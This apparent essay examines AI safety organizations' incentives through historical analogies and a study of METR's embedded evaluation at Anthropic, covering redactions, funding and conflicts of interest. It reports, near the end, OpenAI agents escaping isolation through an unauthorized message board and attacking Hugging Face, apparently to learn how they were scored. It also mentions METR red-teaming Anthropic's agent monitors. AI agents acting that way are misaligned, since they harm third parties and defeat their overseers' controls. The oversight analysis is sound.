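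*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. Over 70 percent of that came from 1,100 additional deaths a year, which works out at about $7.6 million per death. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the figure for deaths. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of it still came from deaths due to air pollution, because coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

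These are estimates of what would have happened without the phase-out, based on hourly data from power plants, and they depend on how one values a life. The size of the net harm is much more doubtful than its existence. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the phase-out could look worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident would be. The phase-out is the clearest case of a restriction that anti-nuclear campaigners wanted and that did more harm than good.

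### Conditions for ending the opposition

The Sierra Club's *Nuclear Power* (1974) opposes new reactors conditionally, "pending" solutions to the problems of reactor safety, spent fuel and weapons material, and regulators able to enforce those solutions. The Statement on Superintelligence has the same form, and neither document specifies who decides when its conditions have been met.

The board readopted the policy in May 2024, after a Sierra Club (2024) committee recommended it. The year before, a council of local leaders had asked the board to "ramp up" the opposition and to plan for an energy transition without new reactors, including small ones. The club now also argues in its *Club Documents* that nuclear power gets in the way of renewable energy. This argument about cost and speed is respectable, but it was not one of the original conditions, and better reactors or waste disposal would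 not answer it. Guidance from the Sierra Club (2025) softens the position slightly by letting branches ask permission not to oppose some bills that contain nuclear subsidies.

Some of the original conditions, however, are still unmet. The United States has never opened a permanent storage site for spent fuel from power reactors. In 1976, California banned new reactors until a state commission found that there was an approved and demonstrated way to dispose of it. The commission could not make that finding, and the ban remained for decades.

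Germany had a similar rule that proved easier to satisfy. From 1977 it made new reactors depend on progress with nuclear waste, and it issued no construction licences for five years. Licensing resumed in 1982, after Germany came to accept realistic plans for disposal instead of a finished solution, though other things had changed by then too. A restriction is likely to end sooner if a credible plan is enough to lift it than if it requires a working repository. The people who write the condition may therefore determine how long the restriction lasts, decades before anyone has to certify that the condition has been met.

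The Union of Concerned Scientists changed its position as concern about the climate grew. In 2018 it warned that utilities would burn more gas if they closed unprofitable reactors early, and it supported temporary financial help for plants that met high safety standards. It kept criticizing lax regulation and unproven designs. Its objections had mostly concerned how well companies and regulators ran the plants, so it could support a good plant without dropping those objections. Finland's Green party went further and endorsed nuclear power in 2022. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth remained opposed.

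The anti-nuclear groups with the broadest objections changed their positions least. This suggests asking whether any particular AI system could satisfy an AI safety organization, or whether the organization objects to AI systems in general.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The financial parallel between anti-nuclear groups and AI safety organizations is weak. Some donors to environmental groups stood to gain if nuclear power failed. Besides Anderson's gift, the Sierra Club accepted about $26 million between 2007 and 2010 from people connected with the gas company Chesapeake Energy, for its campaign against coal. Gas competes with both coal and nuclear power. The newer donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies and would lose money if AI were severely restricted. Anthropic's political giving is more like the nuclear case, if the rules it supports would burden its rivals more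 than Anthropic itself.

The groups also answer to different people. The Sierra Club has a large membership and active local leaders, and anyone who wants it to accept reactors has to persuade many of them, but a few funders could redirect much of the AI safety field within a year or two. The field is therefore less likely to keep an outdated position out of habit, though its course also depends more on whether those few funders are right.

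A group that turns against a technology it once supported may never return to it. The Sierra Club's board accepted the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant by 9 to 1, opposed all new power reactors eight years later, and has not reversed that position in the half century since. Defenders of AI safety organizations point out that some of their founders once wanted to build superintelligence, but the Sierra Club's history makes this less reassuring. Still, Yudkowsky's hopes for superintelligence were much stronger than the club's acceptance of a power station, and he says he still wants it to exist one day.

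The largest difference is the harm people fear. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) argues that severe precaution makes sense only against ruin on a global scale, and that the harm from nuclear energy is comparatively limited and well understood. Even after Chernobyl, other countries could study what had gone wrong and improve their reactors. Hundreds of plants have since run for decades, so a campaigner who was reasonably worried in 1974 could compare nuclear power's record with coal's in 2010. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Refusing for years to approve one is therefore easier to defend than refusing for years to approve reactors, and harder to correct if it is mistaken. The category of ruin can also be stretched, since the same paper puts genetically modified crops in it and argues for severe limits on them.

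The timing of a ban may matter as much as the danger. Kolb found that movements did best in countries such as Denmark and Ireland, which had not yet built a power reactor and had little to lose by giving up nuclear power. In California and at the Union of Concerned Scientists, people changed their minds about plants that were already running, whose closure would have caused visible losses. A ban on superintelligence would come before anyone had built it, so voters would have no working system to show them what they were giving up.

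## What do campaigns and foundations do when their work is finished?

If somebody certified that AI was ready, a safety organization could dispute the finding, take up another cause or close. Some anti-nuclear groups found new objections to reactors decades after their first. Charities that clearly reached their goals have moved to other causes or closed, and several large foundations have planned their closure years ahead.

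### How a means becomes an end

In his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels described the danger of organizations outliving their purpose. He had watched Europe's socialist parties, especially Germany's Social Democrats, acquire paid officials, newspapers and large funds. Leaders who depended on the party for their income and status grew wary of anything that might provoke the government into suppressing it, including the revolution their party called for. Michels argued that a small leadership ends up running every large organization, however democratic it was at the start, and comes to treat the organization as an end in itself. Later sociologists called this drift from an organization's original aim towards its own survival "goal displacement".

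On this view, an AI safety group would keep finding dangers for as long as its staff needed work. But Michels studied parties that were nowhere near their goal, so their leaders could always say the struggle continued, which the leaders of a charity that has plainly won can't do.

### The charity that beat polio

In 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later called the March of Dimes, to fight polio, and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that the foundation had 3,100 county chapters and relied on small donations from tens of millions of people. When Jonas Salk began work on a vaccine with the foundation's money in 1951, O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car would soon be obsolete. He hired Melvin Glasser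 to think about what the foundation would do next.

In early 1954, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, Gallup asked 2,000 people which other causes they might support. Researchers at Columbia University also interviewed 234 of the foundation's chapter leaders. Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new mission. One was that the health problem had to threaten people in every region and class, which suited a charity that relied on small gifts. The vaccine proved safe and effective in April 1955. The following year O'Connor, Glasser and two colleagues met in the Bahamas and chose arthritis and birth defects. Glasser considered the problems of old age a huge public health concern, but the group had rejected them, partly because O'Connor thought the chapters wouldn't be interested.

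The Columbia sociologist David Sills studied the foundation in *The Volunteers* (1957). According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, he asked what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion after they have done their job. Sills thought goal displacement was avoidable. He considered it healthy for an organization that had succeeded to adopt a new goal that used the same skills. He expected the foundation to adapt this way because many volunteers already valued it for more than its work on polio. O'Connor went further and said that disbanding it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". Neither man was neutral. Sills worked at the research bureau the foundation had hired, and his book grew out of those interviews.

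Others saw a charity looking for reasons to exist. When O'Connor announced the new program in July 1958, another charity was already working on arthritis, and its chapters had refused a merger. Time's *Foundation Fight* described the two foundations as quarrelling over "which one has the franchise to help the sick".

There is evidence for both views. The foundation began looking for a new mission before it had completed the old one, and it chose partly by what would appeal to donors. But it also still had polio patients to care for. According to Time, it had raised $560 million in 20 years and spent $34 million, or about 6 percent, on the research behind the vaccine. Much of the rest had paid for the care of patients, who still needed help after 1955. By 1959, however, the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. In 1960 O'Connor ended the aid to patients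 while the foundation was expanding into arthritis and birth defects. A charity that cared only about finishing its original job would have put those patients first.

The new work was still valuable. By late 1964 the foundation supported 51 centres for treating and studying birth defects. But it struggled to survive because the public had decided that polio was over. Donations fell for ten years and recovered only after the foundation dropped arthritis and concentrated on birth defects. Even without adjusting for inflation, they didn't return to their 1954 peak of $64 million until the 1980s.

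The foundation never denied that the vaccine worked, which matters most for the comparison with AI. It paid for the field trial that showed the vaccine was effective, and Glasser interrupted his planning for 18 months to help direct the trial. A separate team at the University of Michigan evaluated the results. Success was probably easier to accept because the foundation had another cause to work on. A funder that could move its AI staff to work on pandemics would similarly lose less by agreeing that AI was ready, but a group that exists to stop superintelligence has no obvious second cause.

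### The campaign that closed

Evan Wolfson founded Freedom to Marry in 2003 to win same-sex couples the right to marry throughout the United States, and promised to close it once they had that right. The Supreme Court ruled in the couples' favour on 26 June 2015. Five months earlier, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015), Wolfson had guaranteed his employees at least three months' pay after the decision, with flexible hours to look for other jobs.

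After the ruling, the group stopped accepting donations, helped its staff find jobs at other nonprofits, and planned to give its leftover money to its partners. Some employees joined a new organization, Freedom for All Americans, which campaigned against discrimination and at first shared the old group's New York office. The group gave its papers to Yale University and, as Dallas Voice reported, closed on 29 February 2016, two months later than planned. Wolfson believed the promise to close had helped the campaign win, because nobody was "trying to keep ourselves in business".

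He could still lose the standing he had built through the cause. He had written his law school thesis on the subject 32 years earlier, and he told the Yale Daily News (*Mr. Marriage closes up shop*, 2015) that he was now asking himself, "Who am I when I'm not Mr. Marriage?" Severance pay doesn't replace that standing, and a prominent critic of AI would face the same question if AI were found ready for its restrictions to be lifted.

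*Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018) examines the donors' part in this campaign. It was written for the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. But safety groups would find Wolfson's example hard to follow in one respect. He didn't have to judge whether he had won, because a Supreme Court ruling settled it. Unless some body has similar authority over AI, a group that promises to close when AI is safe will have to judge for itself whether it is.

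### How a foundation gives away everything

A foundation that wants to avoid goal displacement can adopt a spend-down, a plan to give away all its money and close by a set date or within its donors' lifetimes. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought permanent endowments encouraged bureaucracy and a perfunctory attitude to the work. He required the Rosenwald Fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. The fund helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated South and closed in 1948, 16 years after he died.

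John M. Olin, a manufacturer of chemicals and ammunition, feared instead that later trustees would abandon his free-market views. The Olin Foundation gave away about $370 million, much of it to conservative scholars and legal groups, and closed in 2005. Olin wanted to prevent roughly what the March of Dimes did after polio, which Sills admired.

A foundation that plans to spend its whole endowment starts by setting a closing date. Atlantic Philanthropies, which the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney endowed with almost his entire fortune, decided in 2002 to commit its last grant by the end of 2016 and close by 2020. Under its first charter, the Gates Foundation was to close several decades after its founders' deaths. In 2025 Bill Gates set a closing date of 2045 instead, because he thought the foundation could reach its goals sooner.

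The date helps to determine the payout rate, meaning the share of its assets that a foundation spends each year. Suppose that a foundation has assets *A*, earns a yearly return *r*, and wants to spend the same amount at the end of each of *n* years until nothing is left. Each year it can spend

*A* × *r* / [1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ]

The Gates Foundation has $86 billion, according to Lake (2026), in *Gates Foundation plans to give away $9 billion in 2026*. With an assumed return of 5 percent, the formula gives these results:

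| Yearly spending | Share of the $86 billion | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $4.3 billion | 5% | Forever |
| $6.9 billion | 8% | 20 years |
| $9 billion | 10.5% | About 13 years |

A foundation that plans to close in 20 years can therefore spend 60 percent more each year than one that plans to last forever. The Gates Foundation's actual budget for 2026 is $9 billion, which would use up its present assets by about 2039. It can afford this because Gates has promised it 99 percent of his remaining fortune, worth about $107 billion according to the Associated Press' *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025).

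A market crash is more dangerous for a foundation that is about to close, because it has less time to recover. *Operating for Limited Life* (Lurie, 2020), a history that Atlantic published, reports that Atlantic therefore accepted lower but steadier returns. An AI safety funder with most of its money in AI shares would have to sell many of them to do the same.

A closing foundation's last grants have to leave recipients able to survive without it. Atlantic decided against endowing them because an endowment large enough to produce a useful income would have cost too much. It preferred to fund buildings and new technology rather than hiring, because new staff still need salaries after a grant ends. It also made large final grants to a few strong organizations and set up several new ones under former program directors. Its biggest commitment was a set of fellowships for people working on health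 and inequality. Some of Atlantic's staff and much of its work continued under other names after it closed.

Staff at a closing foundation have a reason to leave early. Atlantic gave each employee a projected leaving date and published its formula for severance pay, which rose with length of service. Anyone who left within three months of the projected date received full severance. Departing staff could also apply for a fellowship of up to a year at another organization, and Atlantic paid at least 80 percent of the salary. It excluded hosts that were hoping for a grant, to avoid conflicts of interest. The Gates Foundation is shrinking more gradually and plans to cut up to 500 of its roughly 2,375 jobs by 2030.

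The final task is to preserve what the foundation learned. Atlantic gave its archives to Cornell University. According to its *Lessons Learned* page, it also commissioned the consultant Tony Proscio, working with Duke University, to write seven reports on its last years.

### What Atlantic regretted

Planning to close let Atlantic give away far more each year than a permanent endowment of its size could, according to Atlantic Philanthropies' *Harvest Time* (2015). But the closing date had little effect at first. Current and former staff and board members said in Atlantic's *2020 Hindsights* (2018) that the foundation had sometimes behaved as if it would last forever, even into 2011. It had no final plan for its grants until 2012, ten years after it decided to close. Lurie attributes the delay partly to three changes of chief executive.

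The lost time caused trouble later. Atlantic had hired too many people between 2004 and 2010, then cut staff so quickly that it couldn't handle all the remaining work. In one project, it funded several California organizations that had never worked together to prepare school students for health care jobs. Atlantic made the grants a few months before the responsible employee left, and paid out most of the five years' money within 18 months. The project struggled from the start. Some other grantees had to scramble for new donors, although Atlantic had told them years earlier that it would close.

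Most of these criticisms come from Atlantic itself. It interviewed no grantees for *2020 Hindsights*, and Lurie's history relies on the foundation's documents and interviews with its leaders and staff. Organizations that lost their main donor might give a less favourable account. But Atlantic's leaders had little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes, so their finding that they started planning too late is credible.

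### What Moskovitz and Tuna have promised

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the field's largest donors, intend to give their fortune away but have not said when they will finish. In 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. They have since gone further, saying in *Our Story* that they will continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door". According to Wikipedia's *Good Ventures*, their foundation aims to spend most or all of its money before they die. Tuna was 25 when she signed the pledge, so the spending could continue into the 2060s or later.

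In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says that the couple are approaching "a spend-down rate". Whether they have reached one depends on which assets are counted. They gave about $800 million through Coefficient in 2025, or 10 percent of the assets that Good Ventures last reported. But Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts the fortune they are giving away at $20 billion. The 2025 giving was 4 percent of that, and repeating it every year would never exhaust the fortune at a 5 percent return. If they supply four-fifths of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026, the rate will be 8 percent, and giving that much every year would use up the money in about 20 years. A steep rise in their charity's Anthropic shares could still add money faster than they spend it.

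Coefficient doesn't plan to close when the couple's money runs out. *An update from Good Ventures* explains that Coefficient always meant to serve other donors once it was giving away enough of that money, and Tuna says she had hoped for this. The plan is sensible, since other rich donors need advice too. It also means that Coefficient, like the March of Dimes, has found new work before finishing its first job.

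No large AI safety funder or well-known grantee appears to have set a closing date or published a condition for closing. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in 2024 after years of administrative trouble with the university, not because its staff thought their work was finished.

### A date or a condition?

A safety group could promise to close when legislators lift the restriction on superintelligence. That would reassure people who fear that it will oppose AI forever, but it would also increase the conflict of interest, because its staff would all lose their jobs when the restriction ended. A fixed closing date avoids this. If a group will close in 2040 whatever anyone decides about AI, its staff can't keep their jobs longer by insisting that AI is unsafe. But nobody knows when AI will be ready. A group that closes in 2040 will be gone ten years too early if the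 restriction has to last until 2050, and will have no work for its last eight years if AI is ready in 2032.

Combining a fixed closing date with a finding of readiness would work better. Suppose a group promises to close in 2040 or two years after a finding of readiness, whichever comes first. Its staff would lose six years of work if the finding came in 2032 and none if it came in 2038. Donors could reduce the loss from an early finding by setting aside severance pay in advance, as Freedom to Marry did on a small scale.

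The condition for closing should be a finding of readiness by a body the group doesn't control, not simply the end of the restriction. Legislators might repeal a restriction under pressure from AI companies while the danger remained, and the group would then have to close even though people still needed it.

Campaign groups could also close when they win a restriction, which is closer to what Freedom to Marry did. Their staff's careers would then no longer depend on keeping the restriction. But the companies it hurt would keep lobbying against it, and the campaigners would no longer be there to reply or to check that governments enforced it. Closing makes more sense when the law creates a well-funded regulator than when it relies on outsiders to report violations.

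### What closing would not solve

Atlantic's experience suggests that a closing funder may rush its last grants. Its former leaders blame late planning more than the deadline, and they recommend planning backwards from the closing date. Coefficient Giving is in a hurry even without a deadline, because its staff think that money is worth more to a safety group today than in two years. A distant closing date would add little to that pressure, but it would remove the chance to correct mistakes with later grants, so the funder would need to try risky projects early.

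Closing also breaks up a team that has taken years to learn its field. This would be a loss in AI safety, where only a few dozen people worldwide work as grantmakers. Many of them could take their knowledge to another funder or a government agency, as Wolfson's staff took theirs to other campaigns. A grantmaker's private judgement of which groups do good work is harder to pass on, and an archive won't contain much of it.

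Some of Atlantic's grantees found new donors, and a funder's closing date does not remove a grantee's own interest in surviving. Grantees that can't find new donors may have a worse problem. Atlantic's chief operating officer, David Sternlieb, said that "growing a nonprofit organization is a lot easier than shrinking one", and Coefficient is now encouraging its strongest grantees to grow. A group that has doubled its staff has more jobs to protect when someone asks whether AI is ready. The funder could reduce this problem by paying for temporary projects or including the cost of an orderly closure in a grant.

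New wealth from AI further weakens the case for spend-down. Anthropic's founders and employees may eventually give more than Moskovitz and Tuna have, so the couple could spend everything without shrinking the field. A closing date would then limit only how long the couple had so much influence over it. That would still be useful, because a grantee with several funders can more easily publish a conclusion that one of them dislikes. Limiting the field as a whole would require the new donors to set closing dates too.

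The best reason for a safety organization to stay open is that the danger might return. An AI system that was safe when certified could become dangerous after an update or in the hands of new users. Polio still needed attention after 1955, and the foundation kept paying for better vaccines. Kevin Jennings, who ran a foundation that had supported same-sex marriage, worried that the court's ruling would create "a false impression that this problem is solved". But any organization that wants to survive can make this argument, so it should be accepted only for specific jobs. Someone would have to keep testing AI systems after a restriction ended, which is a reason to keep an evaluator but not the campaign that demanded the restriction.

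## How independent are the evaluators now working inside AI companies?

If AI systems still need testing after a restriction ends, METR is an obvious candidate to do it, since its reviews are already the closest thing to a readiness certification. In 2026 some of its staff became embedded evaluators at Anthropic, working inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic lets them in voluntarily and can remove confidential material from what they publish.

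### From Amodei's promise to METR's report

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit alongside employees in some banks, and promised that Anthropic would begin without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

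On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. Six METR employees had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team had begun work before Amodei's essay appeared. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates the work from 12 August to 29 October and puts it at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about 28 person-weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

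METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In May, it had objected that Anthropic's earlier evidence, a survey of how people used the models, showed little about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's own research had also found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Inside the company, METR's staff could look at the underlying data.

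They published their findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny reports the estimates below, which compare Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The index is Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI uses to combine many test scores.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
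| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If that is right and the total speed-up is twofold, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

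*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". Much of the public will probably see METR that way, whatever the terms of its access.

The access proved most useful on a smaller point, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly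 two" would have been more informative.

The public statement left out a doubt that readers needed to know about, and nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered the omission without seeing the private report. The statement was not false, since Anthropic thought its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

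### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic allowed METR to publish that disagreement. But it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions, on the grounds that confidential details could help other developers move faster.

The formal terms had improved. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and METR made small changes after the company's comments without altering its conclusions. For the November report, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

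Anthropic therefore removed far more under the better terms, probably because METR had seen far more. Jurkovic and colleagues had read one document, whereas the embedded team had examined internal data that competitors would value. Deeper access can make an evaluator's conclusion better informed but also harder for anyone else to check.

METR tried to compensate for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot judge that evidence for themselves, so they have to rely on METR's interpretation, which requires more trust than relying on it to copy a number correctly.

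In September, METR's Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gives her personal views, that outside scientists should have to trust only evaluators' honesty, not their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, she argued, others can tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepted that some redactions were unavoidable. By her standard, the November report is still a poor basis for judging METR, because the most informative evidence is mostly missing.

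On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, which was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

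White's two reasons are hard to separate. Someone who fears a race to build more powerful AI has good reason to keep research methods from competitors, and so does a company that wants to stay ahead of them. METR's staff are the only outsiders known to have seen enough to judge which reason applies to each redaction. Refusing the committee is harder to defend than redacting a public report, because White did not offer to let the committee's members read the material in confidence.

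### Who pays METR?

METR's finances are its best defense against the charge of bias. It takes no payment from AI companies and cannot accept donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct. Its named supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED. METR reported in an August entry in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 employees, so METR is unlikely to soften a report because it needs the next grant.

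METR's ban on donations from employees matters more now that many of Anthropic's staff plan to give away large fortunes. But its wording would not clearly cover a fund that collected money from those employees and chose the recipients itself. METR already accepts money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's. It also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment in Anthropic.

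In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) examines METR's financial ties to Anthropic's investors. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in Anthropic, funded the organization from which METR separated in 2023. Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut that tie, but reports that the funding it raised over a recent six-month period includes $10 million from a program at RAND, which Coefficient had funded. He suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits that he can't prove it. Even if he is right, the $10 million is only about a seventh of what METR raised in that period, and Coefficient's donors have said that they no longer stand to profit personally from their Anthropic shares.

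Gyges's objection to METR's free use of AI models is better. Companies charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text, but give METR large numbers of tokens for free. He estimates that METR could sell them for many millions of dollars, though he is sure it never would. METR discloses the gift and uses it for evaluations, research and engineering. It can't pay salaries with tokens, but if a company withdrew them, METR would have to buy replacements or abandon some of its research. The company therefore has leverage over METR that is more like its control of access than like a fee.

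METR also has a small financial interest of the kind accelerationists complain about. It has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and it could expect more contracts if more governments required such assessments. METR says the contract provides only a small part of its income.

METR also has a non-financial interest in warning thresholds proving useful. In 2023 it promoted the idea that developers should increase their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many companies have since adopted policies based on that idea. When METR considers whether Anthropic has crossed a warning threshold, it is also helping to show whether this approach works. It would be awkward for METR to find that such thresholds give no useful warning.

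### Friends and former colleagues

The social ties are closer than the financial ones. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges praises the disclosure but thinks it understates the problem. He says an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating the people under audit, or if the accountant's managers had done so with the client's managers. He believes METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under those rules, and suggests that it pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

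People also move between the two sides, as several had already done between Open Philanthropy, METR and Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had concluded. That means the investigator was not examining a spouse's organization at the time, but the reply does not cover when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the position.

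AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. They have a point, since few people outside this circle have the expertise. But Anthropic's October update lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for an evaluator. The field's small size explains the conflict of interest but does not reduce it.

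METR's policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure works best when readers can examine the evidence and allow for possible bias. It works much less well when most of the key evidence is missing, because readers know that some evaluators have friends at the company but can't tell whether this affected the evaluation.

Evaluators' ties to AI companies could bias them in different directions. An evaluator might hesitate to embarrass a friend at Anthropic, but that friend may well worry about AI and welcome a harsh report. Shared beliefs about the danger could make METR too slow to call a system safe, while personal loyalty could make it trust Anthropic's account of its own safeguards too readily.

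### Too weak, or seeking too much power?

Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic can remove it at any time. METR lists 25 technical staff, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. The criticism is fair if it's about the job Amodei described. METR's team took eleven weeks to study one question, and they didn't have to check every safety commitment or watch every training run. METR also can't punish anyone, whereas the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison work for governments that can punish a bank. METR itself had earlier asked people not to regard its informal pilots on GPT-4 and Claude as audits.

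METR needs Anthropic's permission to see the models and records it assesses. Gyges expects METR's staff to know that they will have to leave if they "don't play nice". Henry Papadatos, who runs the ratings group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary steps are good but rest only on "their goodwill". Laws are unlikely to require such steps soon, at least in the United States, where the White House prefers to let the industry find ways to police itself.

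So far, METR has kept its access despite its criticism. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In May METR rejected the company's reasoning about automated research. Anthropic gave METR more access a few months later, and did not prevent it from disputing the August statement about the factor of two.

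This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had just publicly promised independent evaluation, so removing METR in November would have been very embarrassing. METR had also agreed, in its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, that the risk in question was low, so it had not reached the conclusion that would hurt Anthropic most. Nobody knows what would happen if METR found that a model was too dangerous to release just as the company was ready to sell it.

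Other critics think METR wants too much power. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against internet censorship, describes groups like METR as activists seeking power over the AI industry. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded that proper validation "requires deep access to internal systems". In flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blogger objects that METR has presented an old problem as a new one in a way that justifies a permanent role for evaluators.

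METR would gain influence from such a role. It already has some, since its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about incidents with AI agents. But it can't stop a company from training or releasing a model. The discovery about Anthropic's private estimate is also a good reason for deep access, whether or not METR benefits. The blogger's complaint would be stronger if METR had learned nothing inside that it couldn't have found from outside.

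These critics seem to disagree with Gyges, but their arguments imply a similar danger. If METR values a permanent place inside the companies, it has a reason to avoid offending the people who can remove it. Under the present arrangements, an evaluator that wanted power over the industry would need the industry's consent.

### Accenture and the OpenAI investigation

Under a different arrangement, Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consulting firm and another of its embedded evaluators, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough not to depend on one client, but the people in charge of the contract will still want to keep it, and a consulting firm may hope to win other work from an AI company.

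Accenture does not come from the AI safety movement, so accelerationists have less reason to suspect it of alarmism. But Anthropic pays Accenture, which gives it a reason to please Anthropic, so a warning from Accenture would be hard to dismiss and its approval would carry less weight. METR gets its funding elsewhere, so it avoids this pressure, and it has more experience testing for loss of control. Both organizations still need Anthropic's permission to enter, whoever funds them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, adds that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her company is also in early discussions about evaluating Anthropic.

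The investigation of OpenAI's agents shows what an evaluator can publish when the company removes less. After the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, which depends heavily on grants from Coefficient. On 28 July, about four weeks before its report, METR published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer, so readers could compare the report with that standard. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring them.

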